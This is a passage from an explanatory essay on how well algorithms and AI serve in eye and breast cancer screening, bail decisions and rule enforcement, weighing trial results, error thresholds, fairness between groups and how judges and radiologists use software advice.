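A correct result helps only if the patient acts on it. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) describes a trial of 2,378 people at 24 Tanzanian hospitals, half of whom got AI-supported screening. Among people who needed a specialist, 35.9% saw one within eight weeks in the AI group and 18.2% in the standard group. Stanford University researchers saw a similar effect in California, and one of them, David Myung, told KFF Health News that patients are more likely to act on a result they hear immediately than on one that comes weeks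 later. Getting results quickly may matter more here than a few points of sensitivity. Even so, nearly two-thirds of the Tanzanian patients in the AI group who needed a specialist had not seen one after eight weeks.

### Mammography and the MASAI trial

Specialists already read every image in breast cancer screening, so software has to improve on them or save them time. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the full results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In the AI group, software assessed the cancer risk of each examination. Two radiologists read the higher-risk examinations and one read the others. The software also helped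 them spot suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years if none is scheduled. Some are tumours the radiologists missed, and others grew quickly after the screening. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes.

| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
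| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In a mammography trial, radiologists working with AI found a larger share of the cancers and raised no more false alarms. The gain was larger in women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are hard to read. For them, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). AI also reduced the reading workload, by 44% in the trial's interim results (ecancer, January 2026).

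The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI (rate ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), but this difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% lower rate to an 18% higher one.

The trial still counts as a success because it was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. This makes sense when the new method has another advantage, such as saving labour. Researchers fix a margin in advance, and the new method passes if the whole confidence interval stays within it. In MASAI the margin was 20%, so the upper end of the interval had to be below 1.20, and it was 1.18. With a margin of 15%, the new method would have failed on the same data.

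Fixing the margin beforehand stops researchers from choosing one that suits their results, but no statistical rule requires it to be 20%. At the rates in this trial, a method that was 20% worse would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. Whether nearly halving the radiologists' reading would justify that increase depends on how much weight each deserves. That judgement was not needed in this trial, because the best estimate favoured AI on both interval cancers and reading workload.

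At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial did not test replacing radiologists altogether. It is good evidence that software can replace the second reader in most cases. Replacing the first reader too could be harder, because nobody would then look at the mammograms that the software got wrong.

### Why accuracy carries so much weight here

In mammography, the reference standard comes mostly from later findings. A biopsy can usually show what a shadow was, and a tumour that both the radiologist and the program missed may later appear as an interval cancer and be counted as an error for both.

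The standard in the eye trial was the judgement of three people looking at photographs. A better instrument can correct their judgement, but no such instrument exists for a panel deciding whether a post is harassment. Abràmoff and colleagues also measured the thickness of participants' retinas with a scanner and found swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people. The expert readers had noticed it in only six of them. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19, though perhaps because of other damage in the same eyes.

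The choice of standard still affects the score. A nearly identical version of the program had a sensitivity of 97% on an earlier set of laboratory images. The experts who set the standard for those images saw only what the program saw, so disease that didn't show in them could not count as a miss.

Patients and clinics also largely agree about what the software is for, since almost everyone would want their cancer to be found. People may still disagree about how much inconvenience is worth accepting for safety. In child protection, by contrast, a parent may want the agency to leave her alone.

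A false positive is also easier to correct, because it leads to another test and not straight to surgery. A healthy person who gets one loses some time and sleep. A false negative is more serious because nobody examines the patient again until the next screening. With yearly screening, there is a fair chance of catching a slow disease in time, but perhaps not a fast-growing tumour.

### False alarms, harmless cancers and liability

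Somebody still has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each case found. MASAI's figures imply roughly 790 false alarms in each group, or about 2.3 for every cancer found at screening with AI and three without it. Few people would object to that improvement. But if a program found a few more cancers and added ten false alarms for each one, it would not be clearly better or worse.

Existing products differ widely in their error rates. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a test of eight systems on about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London. The systems wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy, and their sensitivity for disease that needed a referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. Some of this variation must come from differences in software quality, but some probably comes from where each company set its threshold.

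The right threshold depends on what happens after an image is flagged. The British evaluations assume that trained graders look at every flagged image and a sample of the others, so a false positive takes a few minutes of a grader's time. If England screened its 2.2 million patients a year this way, the best system would spare graders from reviewing about 1.7 million screening visits, and the worst about 570,000. In California, a false positive can make a patient lose a day's pay and take a long bus ride. As with the bank's fraud software, the same program could sensibly use a low threshold in London and a higher one in Los Angeles.

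The share of patients who have the disease also affects how many referrals are correct. With the sensitivity and specificity from the IDx-DR trial, where 24% of patients had the disease, about three-quarters of the people flagged would have it. In a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that only a third of those flagged have it, and the other two-thirds would be referred unnecessarily.

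#### Overdiagnosis

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never harm the patient. Finding one is called overdiagnosis. The biopsy does show cancer, so measures of accuracy count the finding as a success, not a false positive. The patient may then have an operation she didn't need, and nobody will know, because once she has been treated, nobody can see what would have happened without treatment.

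In the MASAI trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which appeared in the two years or so after screening. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other group, with about 82 and 93 interval cancers respectively. So screening with AI found about 75 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers.

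Women were assigned to AI at random, so the two groups should have started with similar numbers of tumours. Many of the extra cancers found with AI may be ones that would otherwise have been found one or two screenings later. Others may be overdiagnosis. Gommers and colleagues found, reassuringly, that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and sometimes never do. Following both groups for longer would help distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis, since early detection in the AI group should mean fewer cancers there in later rounds. Even with a good estimate of overdiagnosis, someone would have to decide how many unnecessary operations are acceptable for each death that screening prevents, and women with the same facts may reasonably choose differently.

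#### Liability and telling patients

No doctor reads the image when a clinic uses IDx-DR, so the manufacturer accepts liability by contract if the program misses a case and the patient loses her sight. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. It partly answers Weizenbaum's worry that nobody is responsible for what a computer produces, because the patient at least knows whom to sue. It also gives the company a financial reason to set a cautious threshold, and the doctor who relies on the program has no reason to object. Bettelheim and Owens still list liability for most other clinical AI among the open questions about Medicare's plans.

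In surveys that Retinal Physician cites, patients and practitioners in England and in poorer countries supported AI screening as long as humans oversaw it and patients got clear explanations of their results. A fully autonomous program only loosely meets the condition of human oversight.

There is also a practical reason to tell patients. An eye doctor looking for retinopathy may notice other problems, but IDx-DR assesses only retinopathy. In the trial it did not flag six people whose optic nerves had a possible sign of glaucoma, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of them had the disease. A patient who hears "your eyes are fine" may skip the examination that would have found glaucoma. It would be accurate to tell the patient, "You don't have diabetic eye disease that needs a specialist."

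### Doctors who get AI advice and keep the decision

Most hospitals use AI only as decision support, but giving a doctor a good program doesn't always improve the doctor's performance. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people respond to AI recommendations, summarises a 2023 experiment in which Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz gave AI predictions to professional radiologists. On average, the radiologists performed no better with the predictions than without them. One reason was that they gave the predictions less weight than they deserved, which is called automation neglect. For example, a radiologist who thinks a disease is 20% likely might raise that estimate only to 30% after seeing a reliable AI prediction of 70%.

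MASAI's radiologists also kept the decision, and they did find more cancers. One possible explanation is that the software also determined which mammograms a second radiologist read, so it could help even if each radiologist undervalued its advice. The tasks, programs and doctors were different too, so this is only a guess.

Doctors' habits may also change with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced software for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the software's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positives at first and 12% by the second year.

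This could mean that they had learned how often the software was right, or that they had stopped checking it properly. We can't tell which from the override rate alone. Patient mortality didn't change, which is somewhat reassuring, but it is an insensitive measure of missed clots because many of them aren't fatal.

Radiologists also varied widely around this average. Some rejected half of the software's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. For the second group, the software had close to real authority. A patient's treatment could then depend on which radiologist was working that day, the sort of noise a consistent program might have been expected to remove.

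The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because software would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten. Ten years later, neither the Swedish trial nor the American hospital system has done without them. But their work is changing. In the hospital system, lung scans rose by 16% while the number each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. If both figures cover the same period, about 40% fewer radiologists were reading these scans in a typical month. The hospitals may have needed fewer radiologists or moved some to other kinds of scan.

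## Bail: a risk score does not say how much risk to accept

After an arrest in the United States, a judge or another court official decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. No court has yet convicted the defendant, so the purpose isn't punishment. In most places the law requires the judge to consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Judges in New York City base the decision on whether they expect the defendant to miss a court date (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*).

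A risk score therefore seems well suited to bail decisions, since the law requires a prediction and courts have records on many past defendants, including whether they missed a court date. But the two kinds of error in bail usually harm different people, unlike in eye screening, where a missed disease and a needless trip to a specialist both harm the patient. A needless detention harms the defendant, while a crime committed by a released defendant usually harms someone else.

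### How much risk justifies detention

Suppose an offence by a released defendant counts as harm C, and a detention counts as harm K. Assume for now that detention always prevents the offence. A judge who wants to do the least harm should then detain whenever risk × C is greater than K, so the risk threshold is K/C.

If an offence counts as five times as harmful as a detention, the threshold for detention is a 20% risk, so a defendant with a 30% risk is jailed. If an offence counts as only twice as harmful, the threshold is 50% and the same defendant is released. The table gives the total harm for 100 such defendants, counting each detention as one unit.

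| | Offence counts as 5 detentions | Offence counts as 2 detentions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 20% | 50% |
| Harm from releasing all 100 (30 offences) | 150 | 60 |
| Harm from detaining all 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Less harmful choice | Detain | Release |

Two judges could correctly accept the same 30% risk estimate and still disagree about whether to release the defendant. A perfect forecast would end most such disagreements, because it would give every defendant a risk of 0% or 100%. Existing pretrial tools are too imprecise for that, so for many defendants the outcome depends on how much risk the judge will accept.

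K and C also vary from case to case. Detention does more harm to someone who will lose a job over it, and a missed court date is much less serious than a stabbing. A tool that combined missed court dates and violent crimes into one score would hide the difference in seriousness.

The formula above counts detention as a harm even to someone who would have offended. In the earlier bank example, by contrast, refusing a fraudulent payment did no harm. Studies that simply count a court's errors treat bail the same way, because they count a detention as a mistake only if the defendant would not have offended. On that view the threshold is K/(K + C), or 33% instead of 50% when an offence counts twice as much as a detention. A defendant with a 40% risk would go home under the first formula and to jail under the second. Data on reoffending can't show which formula is right, because the question is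 whether the state wrongs people by jailing them for something they haven't done yet.

The law usually specifies the kind of risk but not how high it must be. In Harris County, Texas, a magistrate must find "clear and convincing evidence" that a person charged with a misdemeanour is a flight risk or a risk to public safety before demanding a secured bond, which means money paid up front. This standard sets how strong the evidence of a risk must be, but leaves open whether a 20% risk is enough.

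### New York City's judges and a simulated alternative

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to compare judges with software. The researchers used records of New York City bail cases to train a model made of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They then simulated what would have happened if the model had decided whom to release.

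The obstacle is that nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released, which is called the selective labels problem. If judges jailed people for good reasons that aren't in the record, such as a gang tattoo, assuming they would have behaved like released defendants with the same record would make the software look better than it is.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around much of this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Their caseloads should be alike on average. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose behaviour is on record, and remove the ten with the highest predicted risk, as if they had been jailed. That leaves 80 people at liberty, the same number as under the strict judge, so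 researchers can compare the two groups' records without guessing what anybody in jail would have done.

This method can only test the effect of jailing more people. To simulate releasing defendants whom even lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to make assumptions about them, and they tried several. With that qualification, the model could have cut crime, which here mostly means failure to appear, by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. It could have done either while also reducing racial disparities.

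A city can't have the full reduction in both crime and jailing, so it has to choose one or some mixture of the two. The model's predictions are the same whichever the city chooses.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the accusation was serious. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges' decisions, did better than the judges. Meehl's followers similarly found that a formula that copies an expert's habits leaves out the expert's occasional lapses.

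### Apparent mistakes and different aims

A judge who releases a high-risk defendant may have misjudged the risk, or may have judged it correctly and thought detention worse. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem, because the data record the decision but not what the judge was trying to achieve. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe strict judges as more willing than lenient ones to accept needless detentions in order to prevent crimes.

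In Virginia, where courts introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges departed from its advice partly based on the defendant's age, marital status and employment, usually to be more lenient. Youth tends to raise a risk score, but many people think it also makes an offender less blameworthy. A judge who spares a 19-year-old prison against the tool's advice may know that 19-year-olds reoffend more. The same study found that black defendants got longer sentences than the tool's advice implied, which is harder to defend as the pursuit of an aim other than preventing reoffending.

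Bail is a cleaner test because the law rules out most other aims. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked whether the judges might have been sparing people with jobs or families, and the gains remained. Their strongest evidence is that the extra people jailed by strict judges came from across the whole range of predicted risk. If strict judges simply had a lower threshold, those people would have been the next riskiest. A judge can reasonably choose almost any threshold, but it's hard to think of an aim that this pattern serves.

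Ashesh Rambachan used the same New York data but assumed much less about what judges want. Rambachan looked for decisions that no consistent weighing of crime against detention could explain, and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News. The true share could be higher, since some mistakes can look like unusual preferences, but it is also possible that most judges make no such mistakes.

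Rambachan then simulated two kinds of automation. Automating only the decisions in which judges made systematic mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to judges. Automating all the decisions could give better or worse results, depending on how much weight one puts on crime and on detention. This narrows the case for replacing judges to the decisions in which they err by their own standards.

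### Fairness between groups

A tool can also be equally accurate for two groups by one measure but not by another. Suppose 40 of 100 people in group A would offend if released, and 20 of 100 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would offend | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged as high risk | 60 | 20 |
| Flagged people who would offend | 36 of 60 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| People who would not offend but get a flag | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

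In both groups, a flagged person has a 60% chance of offending. But a person who would not have offended is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. An imperfect tool cannot equalise both measures except in highly unusual circumstances, such as when both groups offend at the same rate, so someone has to decide which inequality is worse.

Most studies of pretrial tools check only whether a flag means the same thing for each racial group. A review of 11 such studies found the tools generally about as valid for one group as another, though three studies found them less valid for defendants of colour. The other measure might have produced a different result. Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't settle the matter either, because most tools use age, and black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones.

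### The Dane County trial

Simulations can't show what judges will do with a score. Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best-known American pretrial tools. The PSA uses nine factors covering age, the current charge and criminal history to score the risks of failure to appear and of new crime from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag for violent crime. Commissioners, the court officials who make bail decisions there, aren't required to follow it, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

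A second formula, the Decision Making Framework, turns the scores into a recommendation on bail and supervision by combining them with state law, local resources, and the community's policies and values. So the county has to decide how much risk to accept and build that decision into the Framework. A commissioner who disagrees with a recommendation may be disagreeing with that decision rather than with the prediction.

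Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report the final results. The commissioner and the lawyers saw the scores and recommendation in a random half of first hearings. The commissioner could release a defendant on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or demand cash bail. The scores had a moderate effect on these decisions. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner didn't. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

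Of the defendants whose scores were shown to the court, 28% committed a new offence before their case ended, compared with 27% of the others. The trial also found no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have sorted people well in Dane County, where defendants with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. Bail may also have hardly affected behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the other 95% would do the same thing either way.

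If that estimate is right, it changes the threshold calculation, which assumed that detention always prevents the offence. Demanding cash bail from 100 people would prevent about five of them from misbehaving. Unless one offence counts at least 20 times as much as the burden of bail on one person, demanding it from everyone does more harm than good. A better risk score wouldn't fix this, because many of the people it identified as most likely to offend would do so with or without bail. The county would need to predict whose behaviour bail would change, and that prediction is harder to check.

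### Comparing the tool with the commissioners

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used interim data from the same trial, covering 1,891 cases, to compare how well commissioners and the tool classified defendants. Commissioners' decisions matched the tool's recommendation in about 75% of cases when they saw it and 70% when they did not, so showing it to them raised agreement by less than six percentage points. When the two disagreed, the tool's recommendation was usually harsher.

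Selective labels are a problem here too, but randomisation gives a way round them. Both halves of the trial should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond, though nobody knows that share. If commissioners with the scores release 20 more of these people per 1,000, they must be demanding cash bail from 20 fewer of them. So the researchers can calculate the difference in errors between the two halves without knowing how many errors there were in either. They found that showing the recommendation made no significant difference.

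Comparing the commissioners with the tool on its own is harder, since no defendant had bail set by the tool alone. When the tool recommended cash bail and the commissioner chose a signature bond, the record shows what the defendant did after release. When the tool recommended a signature bond and the commissioner chose cash bail, the record doesn't show what the defendant would have done on a signature bond, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had. For missed court dates and violent crime, the tool alone made significantly more errors than the commissioners, particularly because it would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it.

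The Dane County and New York studies made different comparisons, so their results don't necessarily conflict. In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues held the number of people in jail fixed and compared how well judges and the model chose whom to detain. In Dane County, the tool came with its own, harsher threshold, and the main measure counted a needless demand for bail as being as bad as a missed offence. If missed offences were given much more weight, the ranking of the tool and the commissioners might change. The New York model was also more elaborate and was built on local data. The Dane County result is good evidence against letting that tool decide with those settings, but weaker evidence that commissioners predict better.

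The same study tested a large language model, Llama 3, in place of the PSA, and it also did worse than the commissioners. Meta released Llama 3 in 2024 and current models are far more capable, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. A stronger model might still improve predictions less than expected. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older statistical methods, possibly because a typical file contains only a few facts, such as age and past convictions. A model that could read clinical reports would have more information.

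### Recommendations and their effect on judges

A recommendation can influence a judge separately from the prediction behind it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studies a natural experiment in which bail judges got recommendations in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright's results fit the idea that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone on the software's advice can point to that advice if the release goes badly. If so, a county could change who goes to jail by moving the cut-off for a "release" recommendation, even if every score stayed the same.

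The wider evidence suggests these tools have had modest effects at most. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 studies in which courts with risk tools had somewhat lower rates of incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely on the tools too much. In Virginia the tool's influence shrank over the years, whereas the radiologists using the blood-clot software overrode it less over time.

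### Overrides: private information and noise

Low reliance on a tool is good only if judges have useful information that the tool lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges often overrode the algorithm's recommendations. To separate skill from preference, they compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, those 80 are compared with the 80 whom the algorithm rates safest. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she is more lenient will therefore do as well as it does, and will do worse only if she chooses the wrong people to release.

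Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had similar politics and experience to the others, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They used the facts in the file in much the same way as the others, but differed in how they used facts that weren't in it. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the less skilled ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and they became more likely to jail low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

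Skilled judges were also much more likely to order counselling or treatment for addiction, which could lower the risk that a forecast only estimates.

A court that wanted to let only the skilled judges override would need many cases per judge to identify them reliably. The study covered just 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people. Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to use the right private information, which seems more practical, although they haven't shown that it works.

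*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how many of judges' decisions a simple formula could reproduce. The researchers took 22,361 bail cases from Harris County, decided by 21 magistrates, and fitted small decision trees to each magistrate's decisions. For 17 of the 21, a tree with at most five levels of questions matched at least 85% of that magistrate's decisions.

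That figure needs two qualifications. First, magistrates refused release without payment in 82.5% of the cases, so a "tree" that always refused would also match most decisions. Some of the trees are clearly better than that, such as the one for a magistrate called Judge 4, whose accuracy averaged about 93% across the two kinds of decision. Second, and more seriously, the researchers first removed the roughly 18% of cases that none of their good trees could explain. Before that, the best tree for each magistrate matched between 61% and 99% of decisions.

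The removed cases are the relevant ones for anyone considering replacing magistrates. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of them and found an explanation for each. Some were clerical errors, such as a form with two incompatible boxes ticked. Others involved charges in another county or details that came out at the hearing. For example, two men faced the same class of family assault charge, but one had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle and the other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their baby. The magistrate released the first man without payment but refused to do so for the second.

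So magistrates do respond to facts that aren't in the file. The study has no data on what defendants did afterwards, so it can't show whether this improved their decisions. The results from the mid-Atlantic city suggest that responding to such facts may not improve most judges' decisions, at least as predictions.

In similar cases, two different magistrates also made the same decision only about 55% of the time, compared with 76% for the same magistrate. Judge 4 and Judge 9 disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Some of this inconsistency may arise because cases matched as similar differ in ways the data miss. But much of it looks like disagreement about how to treat young defendants, so the outcome in each case depends on which magistrate happens to be on duty. A single formula would apply the same policy to everyone, and someone would have to choose that policy openly.

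Manchanda and colleagues don't want to replace magistrates, partly because court records are often wrong and a defendant needs recourse to someone who can act on a correction. This takes no special skill at forecasting, but someone has to ask the defendant why he missed court. In one of the Harris County cases, the record showed a missed court date, and the defendant explained that he had been in custody somewhere else that day. The magistrate released him without payment.

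## Enforcing rules: finding a fact is not the same as finding a violation

Whether a defendant missed a court date is a question of fact, even if court records are sometimes wrong. Enforcing a rule can look just as factual. A school bans short skirts, a teacher looks at a skirt, and it is either short or it isn't. If so, software could enforce the rule by learning to recognise short skirts, and a programmer would only have to add a line of code that reports each one as a violation.

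Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this procedure reproduces people's decisions, and it didn't. People found fewer violations than the logic implies, even though the rules mentioned only the features.

### The labelling experiment

The researchers invented four rules, based on real dress codes, school meal policies, pet rules and forum guidelines. An item broke a rule if it had any one of three features. The last column shows how many more violations applying this definition produced, on average, than people found when they judged the rule directly.

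| Rule | Features that break it | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clothing at an office or school | Shows a lot of skin; has text, graphics or images; includes short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High in sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
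| Comments on a forum | Negative about race, gender, religion or similar; threatening; obscene | Under 8 points |

For each rule, crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled 2,000 photographs or comments. One group gave descriptive labels. They never saw the rule and answered only whether each of the three features was present. If someone said yes to any feature, the researchers counted that as finding a violation. Another group gave normative labels by reading the rule and deciding whether the item broke it. They then ticked the features that justified their decision. Twenty people from each group labelled each item.

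In an invented example, 20 people answer questions about the features of a Labrador in a photograph. Twelve call it large, and nobody thinks it is badly groomed or aggressive. Applying the pet rule to these answers gives 12 findings of violation. Another 20 people read the rule itself, and eight decide that the dog breaks it. If the building goes by majority vote, the Labrador has to leave under the first procedure and can stay under the second, though nobody in either group has made an obvious mistake about the dog.

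Part of the gap could arise because any one of three features is enough to count as a violation. Someone who carelessly answers yes to one question in ten will tick at least one of the three about 27% of the time. But for 11 of the 12 features, people who had read the rule were also less likely to report the feature, so combining the answers can't explain the whole gap.

The two groups gave significantly different labels for 37.8% of the meals, and for 63.3% of contested meals, where at least a fifth of the descriptive labels disagreed with the rest. These figures probably miss many real differences because each group had only 20 people. The Labrador's result of 12 against eight would not count as significant, and an item that divides people evenly would need a gap of roughly 35 percentage points. Only 3.5% of comments showed a significant difference, which is no more than chance could produce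 in a test with a 5% false-positive rate. The average gap for comments is real, but the experiment gives little evidence about any particular comment.

The gap remained when a further group answered the questions about features after reading what the answers were for, such as deciding whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". Knowing the setting could have changed their answers, since a skirt can be short for an office but not for a party. For meals and dogs, the extra context made no significant difference to the descriptive labels. For comments, it raised the share of items with significantly different labels from about 4% to 10%.

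### What models learn from each kind of label

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against normative labels on new items. Under all four rules, the models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and produced more false positives. Training on descriptive labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding noise to 20–40% of the labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. For comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by about 5.5%, compared with about 2.1% for switching to a larger model. The results for comments varied a good deal between training runs.

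So a classifier can be accurate about every feature and still lead to harsher decisions than the people it replaces would make. If a classifier labelled the Labrador "large, well groomed, not aggressive", most people would agree on all three features. The if-then logic would then evict a dog that most people would let stay. The developer might never notice, because the classifier would score perfectly on a test based on descriptive labels. More training data with descriptive labels wouldn't help. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest at least testing such a system on normative labels from the setting where it will be used.

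They suspect that training on descriptive labels is standard practice but found only a few documented examples, including software that checks clothing on construction sites and Perspective, a Google tool that scores comments for toxicity. Developers seldom publish the questions they asked their labellers, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many systems have this problem.

### Leniency, inattention and the limits of the experiment

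The evidence suggests that the people who read the rule weren't carelessly clicking "no" to finish sooner. They took longer than the other group, though they also had one more question, and the researchers rejected work that failed attention checks. Stronger evidence came from asking some people whether items complied with the rule instead of whether they violated it. Anyone clicking "no" out of laziness would then have reported violations everywhere, but the results did not change significantly.

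It is harder to rule out that people were simply lenient. They gave close calls the benefit of the doubt, and Balagopalan and colleagues more or less accept this explanation. The researchers suggest that a wrong finding of violation may harm someone, while a wrong answer about a feature is only a factual error. If so, people were demanding more evidence where a false positive does more harm, as a careful bail judge does.

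Whether this leniency is a mistake depends on the rule. If the rule banned dogs over 20 kilograms and the Labrador weighed 30, a person who let it stay would be misapplying the rule. The word "large" has no such boundary, so somebody has to decide borderline cases, and letting those dogs stay seems at least as defensible as evicting them.

A developer could try to build in the same leniency by raising the threshold, so that the software finds a violation only if it predicts that, say, 70% of people would call the dog large. This might work quite well, but the gap varied between rules, so the developer would still have to ask people about violations to find the right threshold for each.

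The experiment has other limits. The labellers were crowd workers in the United States and Canada who had no stake in the rules, and their answers did not affect whether any real dog could stay in its home. A landlord or a neighbour might have been stricter. The researchers also picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary collection, where most cases are clear.

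The classifiers are also old and far weaker than current models. A modern language model can apply the rule directly to a comment, without any feature labels. That removes the if-then step, but the model may still be less lenient than people. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested current models on 1.25 million comments from the same collection as those in the labelling experiment. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, flagged 22% of them as toxic, while a majority of human raters, answering the same question, called only 7.6% toxic. Sonnet 5.5, a larger model, flagged 27% of a smaller sample.

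Much of the excess came from the word "you". Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that most raters considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those with no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Both people and models were judging toxicity here rather than rule violations, so this harshness has a different cause from the gap in the labelling experiment. Both problems could affect a forum that deleted every comment its software labelled toxic.

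### Training on moral judgements: Delphi

The obvious response is to ask people whether the rule has been broken and train the software on their answers. This helped in the labelling experiment, and it fits the economists' point that every human intervention can become training data. It is still unclear how well this can work when nobody has written the rule down.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements of everyday situations, mostly by American crowd workers. Its outputs can be sensitive to detail. It classes killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On situations it had not seen, it matched the crowd workers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a leading model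 from 2023 that had not been trained on these labels. So software can learn many exceptions from examples, even if nobody can list them in advance.

Delphi also reflected the limited perspective of the people whose moral judgements it was trained on, most of whom were educated white Americans. For example, it classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive. The researchers also tested it on about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". It rejected 1.3% of them, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" cut this to 0.2%. Delphi may have interpreted some of the original statements as descriptions of how poor people are treated, which would again confuse a fact with a norm.

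To avoid relying entirely on the crowd, Jiang and colleagues built a version of Delphi that checks the learned answers against written principles such as "do not kill". It did 3.7 points better on morally charged questions that users had devised to make Delphi fail, and 2 points worse on ordinary ones. They took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that ethics has to use principles and particular judgements to correct each other. But once written principles can be used to change the crowd's answers, agreement with the crowd can no longer be the test of whether an answer is right. The researchers describe Delphi as a predictor of people's moral views and say that it isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions.

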